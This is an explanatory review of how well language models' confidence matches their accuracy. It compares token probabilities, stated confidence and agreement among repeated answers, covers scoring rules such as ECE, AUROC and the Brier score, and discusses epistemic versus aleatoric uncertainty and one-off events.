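# Calibrated Uncertainty in Language Models and the Probability of One-Off Events

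## Calibration, stated confidence and the two kinds of uncertainty

Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to anything that attaches probabilities to claims, and since the early 2020s researchers have applied it to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models answer questions about medicine, law or next year's elections in much the same fluent prose whether the answer is right or wrong. If they also gave a number that tracked the difference, a doctor could check the doubtful answers first, and software acting on the answers could stop and call a person.

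Developers rarely publish evidence that their models produce such a number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of capability and safety tests but no calibration figure. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included one.

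### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The program can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw at random, so that a token with probability 0.3 is picked about 30% of the time. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

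Each probability depends on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole answer is a product. For a question *x* and an answer of tokens *y₁* to *y_T*:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Long answers get very low probabilities however good they are, so many researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is about 0.85.

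Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores the model's answers according to people's preferences and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

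Post-training changes a model's probabilities, sometimes by a lot. A base model may give 60% to one answer and 40% to another, and rewarding the better answer pushes its probability towards 100%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while a version trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the distribution, largely corrected the miscalibration on three different tests.

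### Four ways to get a confidence

Token probability is the one confidence measure that the model computes anyway. It is easiest to interpret when the answer is a single token. Kadavath and colleagues asked questions such as who was the first president of the United States, listed the possible answers with letters, and read off the probability of each letter. Free text is harder to interpret because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split the probability between them. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out that token probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, so when a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability.

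The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt used to generate them. Two researchers who choose different contexts can therefore get very different probabilities for the same answer.

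Some newer systems give probabilities without generating text. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes "decision models", which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in one pass.

Stated confidence, which most papers call verbalised confidence, is the probability a model gives in words or numbers when asked. Kim and Kang asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead shows the model its own full response and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The model generates the number as ordinary text, so it need not match the token probabilities. This method works on any model that writes, including commercial models whose makers release no token probabilities, and it produces the measure that ordinary users can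 see.

Lin and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence. They had it answer about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and used its actual success rate on each type of problem as the target, so if it solved 30% of problems of some type, the target confidence for that type was 30%. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that asking a model for its confidence could work without such training. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all of which had gone through RLHF, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities.

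The probability of "True", usually written P(True), lies between the two. Kadavath and colleagues first have the model answer a question. They then show it that answer in a new prompt, offer the choices (A) True and (B) False, and read the probability of (A). This is also a token probability, but it applies to a judgment of the answer rather than its wording, so it isn't split among paraphrases. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Including twenty examples improved calibration, and on short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

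Self-consistency estimates a model's confidence from the agreement among repeated samples, without access to token probabilities or asking the model how confident it is. Researchers ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness, and count how often each answer appears. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, sampled up to 16 lines of reasoning per question and used the frequency of the answer as its confidence. This method gives a wrong answer 100% confidence if the model repeats it in all 16 samples. It can also give correct answers low confidence when a question has many of them. For example, one of Lin and colleagues' test questions asks for any prime number below 208, so a model could be right every time and rarely repeat an answer.

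These measures can differ on which answers are doubtful. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of them on 50 hard science questions with the model GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence did best when the researchers kept answers in order of confidence, highest first, and measured the errors among those kept. With only 50 questions, all of these differences could be due to chance.

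### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *p*, a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each and 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on those answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a model that uses many different numbers. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

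ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In the example, all the answers fall in one bin and ECE is 0.20. An ECE of zero is perfect, but the result depends on how the answers are binned. If a model is right on 79% of the answers it gives with 71% confidence, and on 71% of those it gives with 79% confidence, a bin with equal numbers of both shows no error because average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

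Sometimes calibration matters most at one end of the scale. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 exam questions. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, error rates ranged from 1.71% to 12.77%, depending on the model. A calibrated model would get at most about 10% of such answers wrong, so the worst of the 13 was overconfident on the answers a user would be most inclined to trust.

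Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. If the model in the example gave 60% every time, its ECE would fall to zero, but its confidence would not help identify the 40 wrong answers. Any forecaster who always reports the base rate, meaning the event's overall frequency, is likewise calibrated but cannot tell one case from another.

Lin and colleagues saw a version of this when they compared their trained GPT-3 with a baseline that assigned the same probability to every arithmetic question. On multiplication and division, the baseline had a calibration error of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for GPT-3's stated confidence. The baseline did worse when the difficulty changed. On another set of questions, which GPT-3 answered correctly far more often than the training problems, the baseline's error rose to 31.1 points, compared with 16.4 for the stated confidence.

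The constant lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence measure to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to each leaves it unchanged.

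The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores 0.04 and a wrong one 0.64, so 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones average 0.28. The table shows how the same 100 answers score under different confidences.

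| Confidence the model gives | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 60% to every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% to 50 answers (45 right), 30% to the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 99% to the 60 right answers, 95% to the 40 wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The model that uses 90% and 30% has the best Brier score because its numbers are calibrated and informative. The model that uses 99% and 95% separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who took its numbers at face value would still accept forty wrong answers at 95%. Someone who knew this pattern could set the cut-off between the two values and reject all forty without losing any right answers.

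As Rafe and Das note, a standard decomposition of the Brier score separates these two qualities. With *b* for the base rate, it runs:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + b(1 − b)

Reliability, despite the name, measures miscalibration, and resolution measures how far the success rates of the different confidence groups lie from the base rate. The last term is 0.24 in the example, whatever confidences the model gives. Giving 80% throughout adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to that 0.24. Using 90% and 30% subtracts 0.09 from it, because each group's success rate lies 0.3 from the average.

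The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* can expect a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest at p = q. Many scores that seem reasonable are not proper. If the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 60% does best by reporting 100%. ECE is not proper either, because a forecaster who reports the base rate every time gets a perfect score.

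Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This is one reason to expect base models to be decently calibrated, at least on text like their training data. RLHF instead rewards answers that people prefer, and that reward need not be a proper scoring rule.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

All these scores treat a probability the same way, whatever kind of uncertainty lies behind it. A coin toss shows that there is more than one kind. A woman about to toss a fair coin asks a friend for the probability of heads, and the friend says 50%. She tosses the coin, catches it under her hand, peeks at it and asks again. According to the statistician David Spiegelhalter in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, most people now hesitate before grudgingly repeating the same number. The hesitation makes sense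 because the uncertainty has changed. Before the toss, nobody could know the result. Now the result is fixed and the woman knows it, so the friend is uncertain only because he or she hasn't seen the coin.

Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is what people attribute to chance in the process itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word.

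Epistemic uncertainty depends on what a person or model knows, so it differs from one to the next. In an example from a University of Dundee teaching text, two players turn their backs on a roulette wheel. The ball lands on 10, and the croupier tells only one of them that the number is even. The probability of 10 roughly doubles for that player and stays the same for the other, even though the ball has already landed.

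Aleatoric uncertainty is also relative, though less obviously, because it depends on how the data are described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of data points that overlap when each point is described by one feature. Even a perfect model could only give probabilities in the overlap. When a second feature is added, the groups no longer overlap and the uncertainty disappears. It is therefore safest to call uncertainty aleatoric when it remains after everything in a given description is known. If a coin is described only as "a fair coin, tossed by hand", the chance of heads is 50%, but a description that included its exact speed and spin might leave much less uncertainty. Researchers dispute whether the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is still valid given this relativity, but the working definitions are clear enough to use.

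In work on language models, "aleatoric" often refers to something other than chance in the sense of a coin toss. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense apply it to ambiguity in the question, such as a prompt with several valid answers or too little context. They use the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty to recommend that a model short of knowledge look things up or get more training, and that a model facing irreducible uncertainty abstain.

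A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which one forecaster is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, and another offers 20% as a best guess from little data. The second forecaster might move to 5% or 60% after seeing one satellite picture.

### Events that happen once

A one-off event is one that nobody can repeat under the same conditions, such as a particular election, a particular court ruling or the first landing on a particular moon. Strictly speaking, every coin toss is unique too, but tosses are similar enough that people can check whether 50% was about right by counting heads over a thousand of them, which they can't do for a single election.

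We can check a temperature forecast against a thermometer, but Spiegelhalter points out that there is no "probability-ometer" to measure the chance of rain on a given day. We can only observe whether it rains. Similarly, if a candidate given a 70% chance of winning loses, the forecast may still have been a good one.

The usual way to assess forecasts of one-off events is to pool them. On Spiegelhalter's favourite interpretation, a 70% forecast means that about 70% of the events to which that forecaster gives 70% should happen. Measuring calibration then requires only a long enough record of different events, with no repeats of any one event, and the same calculation works for quiz questions and elections. However, the record describes only the forecaster's average performance. A set of 70% forecasts can be perfectly calibrated even if the correct probability was 90% for one election and 50%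 for another. Philosophers have argued for a century about whether an event that happens once has a correct probability at all.

One question about language models is whether they can state their uncertainty as probabilities that match how often events occur. Another is whether anyone can separate the uncertainty due to ignorance from the uncertainty due to chance. Answering the first question does not answer the second. For example, a 50% forecast of heads gets a Brier score of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands, and the score is the same if the coin has already landed and is hidden under a hand.

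## Stated confidence and token probability compared on questions with known answers

Most comparisons of stated confidence and token probability use quiz or exam questions, because a program can mark thousands of answers right or wrong. Three groups made such comparisons in 2023 and 2024. One found that stated confidence was better, another preferred agreement among repeated answers, and the third preferred token probability. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups measured.

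### Three early comparisons

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on about 2,800 questions from three sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the alternative. On SciQ, its advantage was small (0.201 against 0.219), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each cut the error to 0.056. Claude 1's stated confidence was slightly worse calibrated than the alternative on both SciQ and TruthfulQA.

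Many chat models gave out no token probabilities, so the researchers instead asked each question ten times and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer. A language model judged which replies meant the same thing. Stated confidence beat this measure, a version of self-consistency, mainly on calibration. When the researchers kept answers in order of confidence and measured the accuracy of those kept, the two measures did almost equally well for ChatGPT on trivia and science questions. For Claude 1, agreement among the ten replies did clearly better on both.

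Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported weaker results for stated confidence in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight sets of questions that included arithmetic, law and business ethics. The models nearly always stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, usually a multiple of five. Average AUROC ranged from 0.51 for GPT-3, which is close to guessing, to 0.63 for GPT-4. In one test, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of school maths problems and gave 100% confidence to every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence couldn't help identify the wrong answers because it was the same for all of them.

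When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times, agreement among the answers separated right from wrong better than stated confidence did. Average AUROC was 0.73 for agreement and 0.56 for stated confidence, and on the maths problems it was 0.93 and 0.55. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference from Tian's result. A model that makes a mistake in a long calculation tends to get a different wrong number each time, so disagreement is a sign of error, but a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten replies.

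*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares stated confidence with token probability. Four models answered questions that people had typed into Google, and added "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer. The researchers also averaged the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and called the answer certain if the average passed a threshold. They then counted how often each measure matched the facts, by calling a right answer certain or a wrong answer uncertain. Token probability matched more often for all four models, by 67% to 53% for ChatGPT and by 73% to 45% for Llama 2.

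Those margins overstate the advantage of token probability. Ni and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on a fifth of the questions, so the token measure was tuned on graded answers from the same test, while the stated measure was not. Llama 2 got only 30% of the questions right, so a rule that called every answer uncertain would have classified 70% of the answers correctly, almost as many as the tuned token measure did. The gap was also small on a set of rare questions that asked for the child of a named person. ChatGPT's token measure classified 88% of those answers correctly, and calling every answer uncertain would have classified 87% correctly.

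The study also found that the two measures were only loosely related. The rank correlation between them across individual answers was between 0.13 and 0.38, depending on the model and the questions. It was usually much higher when the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by token probability and compared group averages, so the two measures follow a common trend, but individual answers scatter widely around it.

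| Study | Form of stated confidence | Compared with | Main scores | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | a probability, or a phrase such as "likely" | most common answer's share of ten replies | ECE, accuracy of answers kept | stated confidence, mainly on ECE |
| Xiong and colleagues | a percentage | agreement among five replies | ECE, AUROC | agreement |
| Ni and colleagues | "certain" or "uncertain" | average token log-probability with a tuned threshold | share of answers judged correctly | token probability |

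Tian and Xiong both compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated replies in nearly the same way, but reached opposite conclusions. They used different questions and prompts. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues had done, its stated confidence was about as well calibrated as agreement (average ECE of 0.178 against 0.187) but still ranked answers less well (AUROC of 0.65 against 0.73). The result from Ni and colleagues concerns token probability, a different measure, so it contradicts neither study.

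### How wording affects a token probability

An answer's token probability can be much higher or much lower than the probability that the claim is true. It can be lower because the model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the Ottoman Empire in 1900, and it assigns a probability of 0.48 to "Constantinople", 0.46 to "Istanbul" and 0.06 to "Ankara". The first two are names for the same city, so the model puts 0.94 on the right city, but the answer it prints has a token probability of only 0.48. Asked for the capital of Australia, the same model assigns 0.60 to "Canberra" and 0.40 to "Sydney". A user who accepted only answers with a token probability above 0.5 would keep "Canberra" and reject "Constantinople", even though the model is much more confident about the Ottoman capital.

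Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would fix this. Grouping repeated replies by meaning, as Tian and colleagues did, approximates that sum. About nine replies in ten would name the right city under one of its two names. The list of alternative wordings is short for a one-word answer but too long to write out for a paragraph.

Translation is the extreme case, because almost every sentence has several good translations. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, describe how valid synonyms split the probability between them, a problem known as surface form competition. Stated confidence should avoid this problem, since a model can judge a word correct without preferring it to a synonym. They tested this on translations from English into five languages, with errors marked by human annotators. Stated confidence identified errors about as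 well as the internal measures, and somewhat better for one of the two models. But the best-calibrated measure was an internal one, the entropy of the token distribution, which is low when the model strongly prefers one token and high when it spreads probability over many. Avoiding surface form competition therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration.

A wrong answer can also have a high token probability. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the ones before it. The same can happen when a model reasons before it answers. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models on maths word problems. By the time a model writes the final number, its working has almost determined it, so the answer's tokens can have probabilities close to 1 even if the working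 contains a mistake. Averaging over the working as well as the answer gave a lower ECE for every model on every problem set, although some differences were within the margin of error.

### The same answers in three contexts

The prompt also affects token probability, because it changes what else the model might write. Kim and Kang measured whether this effect can change which looks better, stated confidence or token probability. They ran five open chat models of seven to nine billion parameters on the three question sets that Tian and colleagues had used and on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. This gave 20 combinations of model and question set, each with 734 to 1,155 answers.

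Each model first answered every question under Tian's prompt, giving a guess and a probability. A program then marked the guess by comparing it with a list of accepted answers. From that point the answer, the mark and the stated confidence stayed fixed. Finally, Kim and Kang placed the same answer after three different texts and recorded the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time:

- the question followed by "Answer:", with the fixed answer at the start of the model's reply (the bare question)
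- the question alone, with a reply that begins "Answer:"
- the prompt that had produced the answer, with a reply that begins "Guess:" (the original prompt)

| Measure, average of 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, reply begins "Answer:" | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

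Whether token probability or stated confidence has the higher AUROC depends on the context. After the bare question, token probability has an AUROC of 0.568, which is only a little better than chance and well below that of stated confidence. After the original prompt, its AUROC rises to 0.757, above that of stated confidence. The AUROC of token probability rises in all 20 combinations. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, the context must change how token probability ranks them as well as the general level of the probabilities.

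Kim and Kang define the gap as the score of stated confidence minus the score of token probability. The absolute AUROC gap averaged 0.145 after the bare question, and switching to the original prompt moved the gap by 0.189. For ECE, the average was 0.304 and the switch moved the gap by 0.287. Changing the context therefore affects the gap by about as much as the gap's average size. The better measure changed with the context in eight of the 20 combinations under ECE and in eight under AUROC, counting only cases where the lead was statistically clear in both contexts.

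The average ECE of token probability hardly changes, from 0.309 to 0.308, because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. The average probability is low after the bare question (0.149), which is close to a model's accuracy when it gets most questions wrong, and high after the original prompt (0.732), which is close when it gets most of them right. The original prompt gave better calibration in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those with accuracy below 50%. Token probability can therefore look well calibrated just because its average happens to be close to the model's accuracy on the questions chosen.

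Kim and Kang then changed the prompt piece by piece. Most of the improvement in ranking came from an instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability made little difference. They don't attribute the effect to any single part of the prompt, but surface form competition would explain much of it. After a bare question, a chat model is likely to begin with words like "The capital of Australia is", so a reply that starts with "Canberra" is improbable however confident the model is. The instruction removes most of the other openings. Consistent with this, the effect was smaller when the models only had to choose a letter from a list of options. AUROC then shifted by an average of 0.043, and the same measure always had the higher AUROC before and after the change.

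The original prompt also has an unfair advantage, because the model chose its answer there. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, generated when the models were told to give a short guess. Token probability ranked these answers best in the prompt that had produced them, at 0.775, compared with 0.730 in Tian's prompt and 0.573 after the bare question. It is therefore better to read token probabilities in the prompt that produced the answer, and to fit any correction there too. A correction fitted in one context and applied in another made the Brier score worse by 0.05 to 0.15.

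Models of up to 72 billion parameters showed shifts at least as large. The study covers short English answers from open models that didn't reason first, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial reasoning model. It does help explain the older disagreement, because Ni and colleagues read token probabilities under a prompt that asked for a short answer and a statement of certainty, and token probability does well in that kind of context. Kim and Kang also reviewed twelve published comparisons, covering fifteen methods. Nine methods took the probability under a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and six under one that did, though for four of the fifteen the paper didn't fully specify the context.

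### Stated confidence in supplied answers

Stated confidence, like token probability, is affected by an answer's wording, even though it is supposed to be about the claim alone. Kim and Kang tested this by writing an answer into the model's reply and letting the model add only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, stated confidence was 11 percentage points higher for the standard form than for the first listed alternative, though both were correct. The standard form was also much closer to what the models would have written themselves.

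Stated confidence also distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers. The models gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. When the researchers wrote the correct answer in its less usual form, the wrong answer got about two points more on average. Absurd answers, taken from other questions, averaged only 18% confidence. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

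These figures are hard to reconcile with an AUROC of about 0.70 unless much of the stated confidence reflects the question and little of it the answer. A model might state high confidence on an easy question about a famous film and low confidence on a hard one about a minor treaty, whatever answer it gives. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simulation that a confidence measure can score well this way. Each simulated question had a difficulty and ten answers, each right or wrong at random with the corresponding probability. A measure based only on difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which are excellent scores, yet it gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence. Xia and colleagues therefore also test whether a measure stays steady when only the wording changes and moves when the meaning does. Common methods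 often failed one test or the other, including some with good calibration or discrimination.

### Prompt wording and response scales

The simplest change that helped in Tian's study was asking for more than one guess. With four guesses, the ECE of ChatGPT's stated confidence fell from 0.234 to 0.065 on SciQ and from 0.389 to 0.203 on TruthfulQA, but the ranking of answers barely improved. Psychologists have found that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step before stating a confidence did not improve its calibration.

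Xiong and colleagues compared five prompts and found that none was always best. Asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 gained most consistently from a prompt that showed it its answer in a new conversation and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. Step-by-step reasoning closed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by making the models more accurate. Their stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%.

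Findings differ on whether models should state their confidence in words or numbers. Tian and colleagues let models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", and used a survey of 123 people to convert each phrase to a probability. Numbers did as well as the phrases or better. Marashian and colleagues found that verbal labels did better in translation. Labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain" for each word gave average ECEs of 0.12 and 0.09 for the two models, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for numbers between 0 and 1. The translation models were mostly underconfident and the trivia models were overconfident, so there is little reason to expect one scale to suit both.

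A model given a finer confidence scale may still use only a few of its values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the model Qwen3-32B classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values in the whole test and stated exactly 95% more than half the time. A user who wanted to check the least certain tenth of the answers would have no way to choose among hundreds of ties. The ties also affect the scoring. Changing how the curve was drawn between tied points moved repeated sampling from the best method to the worst.

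Their remedy combines the two kinds of confidence. The researchers average all the numbers the model might state, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If, for one answer, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to writing "95" and 0.4 to writing "70", it will usually print 95, but the weighted average is 85. Another answer for which it also prints 95 might average 93, so the two answers are no longer tied. Of the methods they compared, this one ranked the answers best, and it needed no extra runs of the model.

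### Confidence and the decision to answer

People want a confidence figure partly so that a model can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence is tied more closely to its decision to answer or decline, or to whether its answer is correct. The design comes from experiments in which a rat first judges a mixture of smells and then decides whether to wait for a reward or give up and start again.

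In the first phase a model answers a multiple-choice question and, in a separate step, states its confidence, either as a number from 0 to 100 or on a scale of ten labelled levels. The model is not told that a decision will follow. In the second phase the model sees its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains, which sends "I don't know" instead. For each confidence measure, Kumaran computed one AUROC for how well it predicted a correct answer and another for how well it predicted commitment.

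Four models without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, took two tests each. Stated confidence on the labelled scale predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in all eight cases, with a median difference of 0.13 in AUROC. For numerical confidence, the median difference was 0.20. Token probability, read from the option letters, predicted commitment and correctness about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02. It also predicted correctness better than the stated measures did, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for theirs.

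The difference alone doesn't prove much. If stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstained whenever it fell below 60%, confidence would predict perfectly whether the model answered and only moderately whether it was correct, even though it reflected only evidence about the truth. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). What remained of token probability after removing what stated confidence could predict was related to both correctness (0.69) and commitment (0.63).

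Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is largely a reading of the model's readiness to stand by its answer. The behavioural results also allow a less striking account. If a model mistakenly treats an obscure name as familiar, the mistake could raise its stated confidence and make it more likely to commit, without showing up in the token probabilities. Stated confidence would then be an attempt to estimate correctness that shares its errors with the decision. On either account, some of what moves stated confidence has nothing to do with whether the answer is right, and a user can't see which part that is. (Kumaran also examined the models' internal states, which belong with the other experiments of that kind.)

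The same pattern held for four reasoning models on four tests, some at expert level. Stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of the 16 cases. But token probability lost its advantage. Kumaran could compute it in seven cases, and stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of them. This fits the result on maths problems, since the probability of the last token carries little information once the reasoning has settled the answer. For the models people now use for difficult work, stated confidence may be the better measure, though both are weak.

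A link between confidence and decisions within one prompt doesn't mean that a model uses its confidence sensibly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, answering has a positive expected score only above 90% confidence. If a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold is 50%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for errors in this way and found that several leading models changed neither their stated confidence nor their willingness to answer. Their confidence should have stayed the same, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is correct, but they should have become less willing to answer as the penalty rose.

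### Confidence in African languages

Nearly all of these tests are in English, the language with the most training text. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared the measures in English and 16 African languages, using professional translations of the same exam questions. The questions are multiple-choice and the token probability is that of the option letter, so different wordings of the same answer can't distort it.

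Across seven open models, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 in the African languages, compared with 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were about equal. The difference appeared in six of the seven models. Stated confidence came from a separate prompt, and the two prompts produced the same answer only 73% of the time, but the difference remained on questions where the answers matched. The difference was small on a second test, about whether one sentence follows from another.

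An ECE of 0.429 is still very poor. The models got about half as many questions right in the African languages as in English, and their confidence did not fall to match. Grimbly corrected most of this error by fitting a formula to questions with known answers in each language, which cut the ECE to about 0.05 for token probability and 0.04 for stated confidence. But a formula that lowers all the confidence scores without changing their order can't improve discrimination. AUROC for token probability was 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English, and for stated confidence it was 0.54 and 0.71.

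Grimbly calculates what share of African-language questions a model could answer if it answered only those it was most confident about and kept its error rate no higher than in English. Using token probability, it could answer 7.6%, with or without the correction. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have let it answer 51%. Token probability is unreliable for speakers of languages such as Wolof and Ewe, whatever the cause. Some of the weakness may be due to the difficulty of the questions rather than the language, because the models' confidence also ranked answers poorly on the hardest English questions.

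### Why known answers test only ignorance

Every question in these studies already had an answer, so apart from ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key, all the uncertainty is epistemic. A model that gives 60% to Canberra as the capital of Australia lacks knowledge. With enough knowledge, it could give 100% to every right answer and get a Brier score of zero. The tests therefore measure how well a model's confidence reflects the gaps in its knowledge.

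Judging chance is a different task from answering questions with known answers. If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that knows this and nothing else about the next toss should give heads a probability of 70%, and reading more books won't justify a higher number. When asked which side will come up, the model might sensibly answer "heads" every time, which would make self-consistency 100% and could put the token probability of "heads" close to 1. Only the stated confidence has a clear reason to be 70%, and scores on trivia or exam questions can't show whether it would be.

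## Calibration across models of different capability

Most of the models in those comparisons were small or are now several years old. Their weaknesses would matter less each year if confidence became more trustworthy as models grew more capable. This could happen in three ways: the gap between confidence and accuracy could shrink, right answers could more reliably receive higher confidence than wrong ones, or models could more often answer "I don't know" when they lack the answer. The evidence is strongest for the first, which is also the easiest to misread.

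### Early evidence from base models

The best-known early evidence that calibration improves with size comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who compared four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. All four had the same design and were trained on 850 billion tokens. The main test was BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors, in a lettered multiple-choice format. Calibration error fell with size in almost all cases, and it fell further when the prompt included five worked examples.

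Calibration depended on the question format. When the researchers showed a single answer and asked whether it was true or false, the largest model was still well calibrated, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy dropped and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it twenty examples didn't fix this. The new option requires a model to judge whether any of the listed answers is right instead of only comparing them, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

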